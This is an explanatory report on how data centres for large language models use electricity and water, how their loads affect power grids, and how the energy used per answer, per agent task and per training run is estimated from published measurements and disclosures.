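# Energy, water and grid costs of data centres for large language models, and why demand is hard to restrain

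## How data centres for language models use electricity and water

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. These programs run in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night and need constant cooling, often with water. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. That is less than 2% of the world's electricity, and it covers all the computing done in data centres, including e-mail and banking. Data centres cause strain because very large sites are built within a few years in a few places, where residents share power plants, lines and sometimes a water supply with them, and pay part of the bill.

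A watt is a rate of electricity use and a watt-hour is an amount. A 10-watt lamp that stays on for 100 hours uses 1,000 watt-hours, which is one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. Data centre figures use larger units. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The equipment a grid needs depends roughly on the watts drawn, and the fuel its plants burn depends roughly on the watt-hours used.

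### From the grid connection to the chip

A large site takes electricity from the grid at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage in stages. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of converters and batteries that keeps the computers running if the grid fails, until the backup generators start. Power supplies in each rack (the tall cabinet that holds the servers) convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators on the circuit board reduce the voltage to below 1 V for the accelerators. Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, that do most of the arithmetic for a language model.

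*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the engineering literature, gives the loss at each step as 2–3% in the site's distribution network, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators beside the chips. Compounded, these losses turn 15–23% of the electricity on this route into heat before it reaches the chips.

The standard measure of a site's overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

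PUE = total electricity the data centre uses ÷ electricity that reaches its computers

With a PUE of 1.2, a site uses another 0.2 kWh on cooling, lighting and electrical losses for every 1 kWh its computers receive. The larger electrical losses, in the rack power supplies and regulators, normally count as computing because they occur after power enters the servers, so they do not raise the PUE. The PUE can also improve while total electricity use rises. Warmer cooling water saves on refrigeration but makes the servers draw more power, so the temperature with the lowest PUE is not necessarily the one with the lowest total use (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026, *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*).

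### From the chip to the air

Computing stores practically no energy, so nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. A 100 MW computing load therefore gives off nearly 100 MW of heat. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, advises anyone puzzled by a cooling system to "follow the heat". In a conventional large site, the heat passes through three fluid circuits. Inside the rack, it is absorbed by air or, in many newer AI racks, by a liquid that runs through metal plates on the chips. A heat exchanger transfers it to a circuit of chilled water. A chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, then moves it to an outdoor circuit that leads to a cooling tower on the roof or beside the building. In the tower, the warm water sprays downward while outside air rises through it. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the rest returns to the chiller at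 a lower temperature.

Most of the water such a site uses evaporates. Turning a litre of water into vapour absorbs roughly 0.68 kWh of heat, so a tower that relied on evaporation alone would need about 1.5 litres for each kWh of heat it removed. Operators also have to drain and replace some of the remaining water, because minerals build up in it. Other sites use a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, with fans that blow outside air across sealed pipes. It needs almost no water after the first filling, though it has usually needed more electricity. A system described as "closed loop" can still use water because, as Masanet notes, the fluid in one circuit can recirculate for years while a water spray outdoors evaporates all summer.

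"Water use" can mean withdrawal, the water a user takes from a source, or consumption, the part the user does not return, mostly because it evaporates. A site that pumps seawater past a heat exchanger and returns it withdraws a lot of water but consumes almost none. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres a site uses per kilowatt-hour of electricity that goes to its computing equipment. Some analysts count all the water that enters the site and others only the water it consumes, so two WUE figures may not be comparable. Neither version includes the water used by the power plants that supply the site, which analysts estimate separately.

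Suppose now that the computers in a data centre draw a steady 100 MW. The size is realistic, since the IEA puts traditional data centres at 10 to 25 MW and the largest AI sites above 100 MW. A year has 8,760 hours, so the computers use

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh = 0.876 TWh

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an average PUE of about 1.145 for American sites that run AI. At that ratio the whole site uses 0.876 × 1.145, or almost exactly 1 TWh a year, and the world total for 2025 would equal about 480 such sites at full load. If the WUE were 1 litre per kWh (a round number chosen for illustration), the site would also use 876 million litres of water a year.

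### Training and inference as electrical loads

The weak point in that calculation is the assumption of a steady 100 MW, and the size of the error depends on what the computers are doing.

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, from a large body of data. It takes place before anyone uses the model, as a single job that runs on thousands or tens of thousands of accelerator chips for days or months. The job proceeds in short rounds, in which each chip uses its own portion of the data to calculate how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and average their results and update the model, and none can start the next round until the exchange is complete. Their power use therefore rises close to its maximum while they all compute, and falls close to idle while they wait for the exchange or for the system to save a copy of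 the model in case of a crash.

In a large cluster, these pauses noticeably change how much power the data centre draws from the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, describes swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts that recur at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds. An electricity meter that reports hourly averages would miss these swings and show a large, roughly steady load. Operators can fill the pauses with unneeded calculations, which wastes energy, or smooth the swings with batteries, which cost money.

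Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, consists of many small jobs that start and end at different times. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, explain that a GPU reads the whole prompt in one burst at 80–90% of its rated power, then writes the answer token by token at 40–60%, because memory speed limits the second stage. One server's power draw therefore fluctuates sharply. Across hundreds of servers, the fluctuations come at different times and largely cancel out, leaving a daily curve that follows users' activity, high in the afternoon and low at night. This smoothing depends on requests arriving independently. Software agents, whose every step can trigger further requests, may make the bursts coincide more often.

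The two kinds of work also differ in how much of the hardware they keep busy. Firms size an inference fleet for its busiest hour, so much of it idles the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues model the average power of a server like this:

average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Smith and colleagues assume a utilisation of 80% for training and, by 2030, 20% for inference, with idle servers drawing 20% of their rated power. If operating power equals rated power, which is a simplification, 100 MW of training servers averages 84 MW over the year and 100 MW of inference servers averages 36 MW. With the same PUE as before, the site uses about 0.84 TWh a year for training or 0.36 TWh for inference. The utilisation figures come largely from conversations with people in the industry, and Smith and colleagues say that hardly any measurements exist to check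 them.

The phrase "a 100 MW data centre" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the computers, the average draw of the whole site, or the grid connection the developer has requested, which is often much larger than either. Smith and colleagues estimate that, on average, around 50% of the capacity of such connections is used. Developers fill a site with servers gradually and leave room for spare equipment, so grid planners do not know how much power the site will take at its busiest.

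### How the grid works

Transmission lines carry electricity from power plants over long distances at high voltage, which reduces losses. Substations then lower the voltage, and local distribution lines deliver the electricity to homes and businesses. Very large data centres often connect directly to the transmission system. *Electricity 101* (2020), an explainer from the research institute Resources for the Future, compares the grid to a pool into which several people pour water. Once the water is in, nobody can tell whose is whose. A data centre on the grid that buys the output of a distant wind farm therefore still draws from the same pool as its neighbours.

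Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. PJM, an operator this report mentions often, runs the grid and the wholesale power market in 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C. Batteries and reservoirs hold only a small share of the electricity a region uses in a day, so plants must produce most of it at the instant customers use it. When demand outruns supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, frequency and voltage rise. Large deviations in either direction can damage equipment, so protective switches disconnect plants or customers, which may worsen the imbalance. If supply runs short, the operator's last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the system running.

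The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power in the United States, distinguishes resource adequacy, meaning enough supply to meet customers' needs, from reliable operation, meaning the ability to withstand sudden disturbances. Data centres affect resource adequacy through the size of their demand, and reliable operation through swings in that demand and sudden disconnections. A region with plenty of power plants could still have trouble with a training cluster whose load changes sharply every few seconds.

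Adequacy depends much more on the peak load, the highest demand in a period, than on annual energy. Two customers might each use 0.876 TWh a year, one by drawing a steady 100 MW and the other by drawing 300 MW for a third of the hours, including hot summer afternoons, and nothing otherwise. The second needs three times as much generating and line capacity. Steady demand makes good use of the equipment that serves it, but a data centre that never slows down adds its entire draw to the regional peak.

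Because plants break down and forecasts miss, grids keep more capacity than they expect to need. The reserve margin measures the surplus:

reserve margin = (available capacity − expected peak demand) ÷ expected peak demand

A region with 115 GW of generating capacity and an expected peak demand of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 15%. If data centres add 5 GW to the peak and the region adds no capacity, the margin falls to 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. If those data centres agree to switch off whenever the grid operator asks, the margin stays at 15%. This is because the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent, subtracts demand that operators can reduce on command before it calculates the margin.

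Planners generally use a peak forecast that demand has an even chance of exceeding, so the reserve margin has to cover ordinary variation in the weather as well as failed plants. *Reserve electric generating capacity helps keep the lights on* (2012), from the US Energy Information Administration, gives Texas in August 2011 as an example. A heat wave pushed demand to 68,294 MW, about 5% above the forecast peak of 64,964 MW, and the state avoided blackouts only by using nearly all of its reserves. Every customer on a grid relies on the same reserve, whoever uses it up, so it can be compared to a commons.

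### How researchers measure the effects

Consumption, prices, reliability, water and pollution each require different evidence. Researchers can meter a server to measure the energy used for one answer, but this leaves out idle machines elsewhere in the fleet and, unless they add it, cooling. They can estimate the annual consumption of a country's servers by multiplying the number of servers by the power each one draws, but the total gives little information about when or where the demand occurs. Progress on one measure also does not ensure progress on the others, and Mughees and colleagues stress that lower energy per token does not necessarily reduce peak demand, grid disturbances or carbon emissions.

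Statistical studies of electricity prices compare states or years with more and fewer data centres. They use prices that customers paid, but many other things also affect bills, and the data do not yet include the cost of power lines still under construction. Simulations model a power market with and without the data centres. This isolates their effect if the market model is right, but the result is usually a wholesale price, which is quite different from what a household pays.

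Reliability researchers depend on records of disturbances to learn how equipment behaved when something went wrong. But a grid can run on thin reserves for years without a blackout, and the records do not capture the risk it carried in that time. Water figures are mostly estimates, Masanet explains, because many operators do not disclose how much individual sites use, and water use that is modest nationally can still cause serious trouble in one dry county. Analysts estimate pollution by multiplying electricity use by the emissions per kilowatt-hour. Their results for the same building differ depending on whether they base that rate on the average of all plants on the grid, the plants that run harder because of the data centre, or the clean energy contracts its owner has signed.

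## Measurements of the energy used by one answer or task

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), an open database of published figures, lists 33 estimates of the energy used for one short chatbot answer, ranging from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. Part of the spread is real, because large models need more energy than small ones. The rest arises because researchers count different equipment and mean different tasks by "one answer".

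### What the hardware does with a request

A model reads the prompt in the prefill stage of a request and writes the answer token by token in the decode stage. Each new token depends on every token before it. To avoid repeating the whole calculation at each step, the GPU stores a block of numbers for every token it has already processed in a key-value (KV) cache. It reads the whole cache each time it writes a new token, so adding a word to a long conversation takes more energy than adding one to a short conversation.

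Batching saves energy by running many users' requests on the same chips at the same time. A GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token it writes, and one fetch can serve twenty users almost as easily as one. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving on a server with two of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, running an open model with 27 billion parameters. When the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second, the GPUs' power rose only from 662 W to 802 W, while output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second. The whole server's energy use fell from 2.96 joules (J) per token to 0.92 J. A joule is one watt for one second, so 3,600 J make 1 Wh.

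Chat programs and software agents resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the notes from the previous request, so the GPU can skip prefill for the unchanged text. It still has to read those notes during decode.

### How energy grows with length

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, turned this account into a formula. They counted the arithmetic operations and memory accesses in each stage, dropped the terms that hardly mattered, and fitted four constants to energy readings from 13 open models on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. For one of these models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, their constants give approximately

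energy in joules = 0.018 × N + 0.000034 × (C × A + A²/2) + 0.025 × A

Here N is the number of prompt tokens the GPU must process afresh, C is the length of the whole prompt including any cached part, and A is the number of tokens in the answer. The first term is the energy used for prefill, the second is the energy used to read the notes repeatedly, and the third is a fixed amount of energy for each token written. Because the second term multiplies prompt length by answer length, a flat price per token is a poor guide to energy use.

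Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied the formula to a typical request from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose agent sends the model very long prompts. The median request has 68,000 tokens of input, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 tokens of output. Without caching, it would take 1,788 J. Caching cuts this to 669 J by removing most of the prefill, but 574 J of the remainder is used to read the notes. A request with a 5,000-token prompt and the same answer would take 138 J. Each extra token of output uses 2.35 J with the long context and 0.20 J with the short one, and caching doesn't change either figure.

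Reasoning models write out intermediate working, which the user may never see, before they reply, and all of it counts towards A. On a set of competition mathematics problems, increasing the output of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, from about 2,000 to about 11,900 tokens per problem raised its accuracy from 3% to 46%. By the formula, this less than sixfold increase in output multiplied the energy by 25.

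Measurements do not always show such steep growth. Luo and colleagues ran mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, the model wrote 21–75% more tokens per problem, yet the energy per token changed by less than 1%, probably because they sent the server one problem at a time. When a server handles a single request, all the energy used to fetch the model's parameters at each step goes to that request, and it far exceeds the energy used to read the stored data about earlier tokens. The SIMPLE formula is based on measurements from runs with up to 1,000 requests in progress, which share the parameter fetches but each have their own stored data to read. If this explanation is right, long contexts raise the energy per token most when a server handles many requests at once, as in a busy commercial service.

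The formula's average error is about 12%. It covers only the GPU, not the rest of the server or the building, and ignores batch size. The 13 models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, whereas the leading commercial models are far larger and often built differently. The formula is therefore better evidence of how energy use changes with length than of how many joules a commercial answer uses.

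### Google's measurement of a text prompt

The most detailed figures from inside a commercial service come from Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Google identified every model that served text prompts in the Gemini app, including the small ones that sort and route requests. It logged the power of the machines assigned to those models, added building overhead, and divided by the number of prompts. The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Active accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory that support them 0.06 Wh, idle machines held ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02 Wh.

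Elsworth and colleagues also give a figure of 0.10 Wh, meant to resemble earlier benchmark studies. It counts only active accelerators, and only in the tenth of Google's data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Accelerators across the whole fleet averaged 0.14 Wh, so 0.04 Wh of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh comes from choosing the most efficient sites, and the other 0.10 Wh comes from leaving out equipment.

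Elsworth and colleagues arrived at Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by working out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranking the models, and reporting the average for whichever model served the middle prompt. They avoided the overall mean because a small share of prompts, some with very high token counts, used a disproportionate amount of energy. This is reasonable for describing a typical user, but long reasoning barely affects the result, and multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts does not give Google's total. Couch (2026) complains in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed how many tokens its typical prompt contains. OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which does not explain the method.

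Google's count covers only text and excludes training, data storage, the network outside the data centre and the user's device. TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water* reports that work was still under way to include images, video and "deep research", in which the model searches and reads at length before it answers.

To estimate water use, Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy that reaches the computers by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average WUE of the data centres that serve Google's language models. The result is 0.26 mL per median prompt, about five drops. Like any WUE figure, it leaves out the water used by power plants, and whether to include that water is one of the main disputes over water estimates.

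Estimates from outside Google are close to 0.24 Wh when they assume an efficient, heavily used service. In the Microsoft study *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) calculated a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They found that well-known public estimates based on less realistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high.

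### Putting published estimates on one scale

TokWatt, which Bahi published in October 2026, contains 134 energy estimates from 13 sources. Bahi made them comparable by having each cover the whole server and the overhead of the building, but not idle machines or the manufacture of hardware. Bahi multiplied estimates that covered only accelerators by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its accelerator figure, and those that covered the server but not the building by 1.13, a typical PUE. Only 22 estimates needed either correction.

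Bahi tested the method on Google's two figures, a narrow one of 0.10 Wh and a fuller one of 0.24 Wh. The method converted the narrow figure to 0.17 Wh, 28% below the fuller one, because a multiplier for missing equipment cannot correct for having sampled the best data centres. Bahi then chose a reference set of suitable estimates for each kind of task and took its median.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates in the reference set |
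|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The energy used by a short answer is the best-established figure. Five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a generic large service, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. They are Google's measurement, Altman's statement and three calculations by different groups. The older figure of about 3 Wh, which is still quoted, dates from 2023 and is based on early assumptions about hardware.

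The evidence quickly gets weaker further down the table. Of the 134 estimates, only 22 are measured, while 98 are modelled, meaning they were calculated from a service's speed and assumptions about its hardware. One modelling study, by Jegham and colleagues, supplies 91 of the 134. It accounts for three of the seven estimates behind the short answer but nine of the ten behind the reasoning answer, so the 4.7 Wh figure mostly reflects that study. The video figure comes from open models and has such a wide range that its central value means little, and the agent figure comes from one person.

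### Agents

An agent lets a model work through a task in steps. The model outputs an instruction, such as to open a file or run a test. The agent software carries it out and sends back the result, and the model generates the next instruction. Each step is a separate request to the model that includes the whole history of the task so far.

TokWatt's figure of 150 Wh for a delegated task comes from Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 1,138 prompts he typed set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these were cached tokens that the model reread, and 0.4% were output. Hausfather's best estimate of the energy used is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt.

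The logs give exact token counts, but Anthropic does not publish the energy per token. Hausfather therefore tried three published sets of conversion factors, which gave totals between about 70 and 330 kWh. His central assumption is that re-reading a cached token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price. The SIMPLE formula suggests that this assumption is unreliable. For the Copilot request, a cached token takes about a third as much energy as a new one, and that share varies with the length of the answer and the design of the model, while the price ratio is fixed.

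Couch, a software developer, made a similar estimate from his own logs and called it "napkin math". His median Claude Code session used 41 Wh, or about 8 Wh for each of its five typed messages, compared with Hausfather's 150 Wh per message. Most of the difference comes from how the two men work, since Couch's median session processed about 600,000 tokens and Hausfather's about ten million. The two estimates are not independent, because Couch's conversion factors are among the three sets that Hausfather used.

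An energy estimate can depend even more on the formula than on the user. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) applied two formulas to ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code logs, which covered 752 requests and nearly a billion tokens. The paper's own formula, which includes the energy used to read cached context, gave about 250 kWh, or roughly 330 Wh per request. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that counts only output tokens, gave about 10 kWh, or roughly 13 Wh per request.

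Vartziotis and colleagues say nobody has tested either method on long cached contexts. They calibrated theirs on prompts of about 500 tokens, but a typical call in the logs carried more than 150,000. They place their figure towards the high end of the plausible range. The low figure is more clearly flawed because it would not change if the context grew a hundredfold. By Vartziotis and colleagues' formula, starting each task in a fresh session would cut energy use by up to 60%. The true saving would be smaller because the agent would have to look up some of the lost information again.

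Luo and colleagues gave an agent running the 27-billion-parameter model 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and recorded the power of the whole server. Each task took about 2,989 kJ, or 830 Wh. Nearly half the agent's actions were shell commands, which often ran tests. While the agent waited for them, GPU power fell from around 800 W to 150 W, but the CPUs kept running. Measuring only the GPUs would have missed about 44% of the energy.

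This measurement was careful, but the situation was unusual because the server ran only the agent's task. The agent used 58.4 J per output token, 63 times as much as the same server used when busy with batched chat requests. Solving a single mathematics problem, with a short prompt and no tools to wait for, used 29.8 J per token on the same server, 32 times the batched figure. The lack of batching therefore seems to explain most of the gap, while long contexts and waiting for tools seem to explain only about the last doubling. In a commercial service, other customers' requests would fill the pauses and spread the energy needed to fetch the parameters over more tokens.

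The measurements also give a rough lower bound on the energy used per task. At 58.4 J per token, a task produced about 51,000 tokens. At the batched rate of 0.92 J, those tokens would take 47 kJ, or 13 Wh. A provider running this model on this hardware could not get that low, because the batched rate comes from short chat prompts and an agent's prompts are long. In service, such a task should use between 13 and 830 Wh. This range includes Hausfather's 150 Wh but is too wide to give it much support.

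Failed attempts also use energy. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran 11,621 small tasks on three kinds of machine and included every attempt in the energy total for its task. In one case, an agent failed twice and succeeded on the third try, using a total of 487 J over 21 model calls. The successful attempt alone used 159 J, and the average of 23 J per call does not show that any attempts failed. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the agent used more energy per correct result than a single call to the same model. The other four involved a calculation that the model usually got wrong by itself and that the agent passed to a calculator.

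### Cheaper answers and larger tasks

The energy used for the same task falls quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini text prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Better models account for a 23-fold reduction and fuller use of the machines for a further 1.4-fold. Model improvements include activating only the part of a large model that a prompt needs and training small models to imitate large ones. Hausfather also cites an estimate that AI chips can now do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016.

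Meanwhile, people have moved to tasks that need far more computation. By TokWatt's values, a reasoning answer uses about 14 times as much energy as a short answer, a video clip 360 times and a delegated coding task 440 times. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times the energy of ordinary ones, because they generate more tokens and a chip can process fewer such queries at once. Even if the energy used by a delegated coding task fell 33-fold, from 150 Wh to about 4.5 Wh, it would still be 13 times that of a short answer today. Cheaper computing may also encourage people to use more of it, which economists call rebound.

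To see what this means for a grid, one can convert use per person into average power:

average power in GW = billions of people × Wh per person per day ÷ 24

Suppose that a billion people each ask ten short questions a day. At 0.34 Wh per answer, each person uses 3.4 Wh a day, and the average draw is

1 × 3.4 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.14 GW

That is little more than one large data centre. Now suppose that 100 million people, a tenth as many, each delegate five tasks a day to an agent. At 150 Wh per task, each person uses 750 Wh a day:

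0.1 × 750 ÷ 24 ≈ 3.1 GW

The smaller group draws 22 times as much power as the larger one. Over a year, the smaller group would use about 27 TWh, compared with the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025.

The second result is uncertain because estimates of the energy used per agent task vary widely. Hausfather's range of 60 to 290 Wh per task gives 1.3 to 6.0 GW, and the two methods that Vartziotis and colleagues compared would give about 0.3 or 6.9 GW. Even at the lowest estimate, the 100 million people with agents would draw about twice as much power as the billion asking questions.

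Both results are averages over the day, and they leave out training and idle machines. The peak could be much higher. If the 100 million people worked in the same region and delegated all their tasks within the same eight hours, the draw would be about 9.4 GW.

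## Estimates of the energy used to train a model

Estimates of the energy per answer mostly leave out the energy used to make the model in the first place. Developers rarely publish that figure, but anyone who knows roughly how much arithmetic a training run took can estimate it:

energy = operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilisation) × power per chip

Training a recent frontier model takes about 10²⁶ additions and multiplications, known as FLOPs, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI. If everyone on Earth did one per second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

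### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the developer uses NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022 that can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose also that it reaches 35% of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The H100's own rating is 0.7 kW. Its share of the server's other parts, the network and the cooling roughly doubles this, to 1.4 kW. Then

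10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 79 million chip-hours

79 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 111 GWh

A billion people who each asked ten short questions a day would use as much in about 33 days, at 0.34 Wh per answer.

All three assumptions are open to argument, and the result moves a good deal with each of them.

| Change to one assumption | Energy for 10²⁶ operations (GWh) |
|---|---|
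| None | 111 |
| Utilisation of 25% | 156 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 78 |
| 1.75 kW per chip | 139 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 56 |
| Chips three years newer | 40 |

The 1.75 kW comes from Epoch AI's rule for whole sites, which multiplies the chip's rated power by 2.5. The rule estimates the capacity a site needs, so it probably overstates average use. The last row assumes that leading chips do 40% more arithmetic per joule each year, the trend reported in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. Energy estimates based on the same number of operations could therefore differ fourfold.

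### What developers disclose

Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1, the fact sheet issued with the model, is one of the fuller disclosures. It gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's technical paper gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Together these imply 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about 35% of the H100's peak, so a large developer has achieved the utilisation assumed above. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run used about 43 GWh. The card lists only the chip's 700 W rating, which would give 22 GWh. Chip-hours are good evidence of how long the hardware was busy, but readers still have to estimate the power drawn by the rest of the data centre.

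DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, or about 4 GWh by the same method. The company said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but much of the commentary omitted this caveat.

In 2025 the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model, which also counts the manufacture of the servers. It estimates that training and 18 months of use together consumed 281,000 cubic metres (281 million litres) of water. Most developers have disclosed less about water. But the analysis reports emissions, water and materials, not kilowatt-hours, and it combines training with use, so readers cannot work out how much electricity the training run used.

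The largest American developers disclose less about their newest models. An exception is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Training each of these models would therefore have taken less than about 111 GWh on H100s, and perhaps less than 40 GWh on newer chips.

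Kaplan's statement gives an upper limit and no figure for any single model. It covers only "most" models, and the exceptions are probably the largest. Nobody outside Anthropic can check it. But it is first-hand evidence on a quantity that outsiders had been guessing at, and it suggests that their guesses were too high.

### Reconstructions from outside

The guesses went wrong in an instructive way. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text (two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction), so

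operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. Outsiders know neither number. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had inferred the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from the cost of serving them, which requires assumptions about the company's profit margin and how fully it uses its chips. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's statement he lowered these to 450 billion and 60, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵.

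The number of operations fell by three quarters, but Nesov's estimate of the hardware only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He had also dropped his assumption that Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as 16-bit. With the utilisation and power assumed above, his old figures imply about 170 GWh and his new ones about 80 GWh. An error in the count of operations does not carry over in full to the energy, and comparing two counts requires knowing which kind of operation each one covers.

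Ostrovsky writes that training the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as would power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. This could mean the town's household electricity or its share of total American energy use, including petrol, heating and industry, and the two differ by a factor of nearly twenty. Ostrovsky puts an American household's electricity use at 29 kWh a day, so a town of that size, with about 1,600 households, would use only 17 GWh a year, less than Llama 3.1 took. Total energy use is about 80 MWh per American each year, or about 320 GWh for 4,000 people. Only the second figure fits a run of Grok 4's size.

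### Satellite images and permits

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. The IEA uses satellites to track data centres designed specifically for AI, which it calls AI factories, and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Analysts can look for cooling equipment from above, and Ostrovsky's overview includes a satellite view of Meta's Prometheus campus with the coolers outlined. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, so the coolers limit how much power the computers can draw. Permits and utility plans give another limit. For Meta's Louisiana site, Epoch AI lists three planned gas turbines with a combined capacity of 2,260 MW, alongside Mark Zuckerberg's statement that the site would exceed 2 GW.

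These are upper limits, and the actual load may be far lower, because a photograph doesn't show how many of the halls contain servers, and owners install spare coolers and turbines. Converting megawatts to operations requires further assumptions about the chips, and Epoch AI calls its figure for the Louisiana site "a very rough estimate". Outsiders also can't tell whether a campus is training one model, training ten, or answering customers' queries.

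The images and permits can rule out some claims. Ostrovsky mentions a 140 MW site that xAI brought online in 122 days. At 1.4 kW per chip, it has room for 100,000 H100s, which would need about 33 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at the utilisation assumed above. A claim that such a site had done this in a week would be false.

### Everything besides the final run

All the figures so far describe the run that produced the released model, or something close to it. Before that run, a developer tests designs at smaller scale and abandons some large runs partway. It may also use an existing model to write synthetic data, text for training the new one. After pretraining, the first stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Writing synthetic data and attempting tasks are both largely inference, meaning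 running a model, though their purpose is training.

It can also be unclear which model the energy should be assigned to. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes data from Kaplan's post on three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, was nearly identical, while their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140. The most likely explanation is that they shared most of their pretraining. If so, one could assign the energy used for the shared pretraining to the first model, divide it among the three, or count it in full for each.

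Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than 25% of research and development (R&D) computing at each of three developers: OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. If that ratio held for a model whose final run used 111 GWh, its other R&D would have used at least another 330 GWh. The ratio is only a rough guide for a single model because it averages over everything a company worked on.

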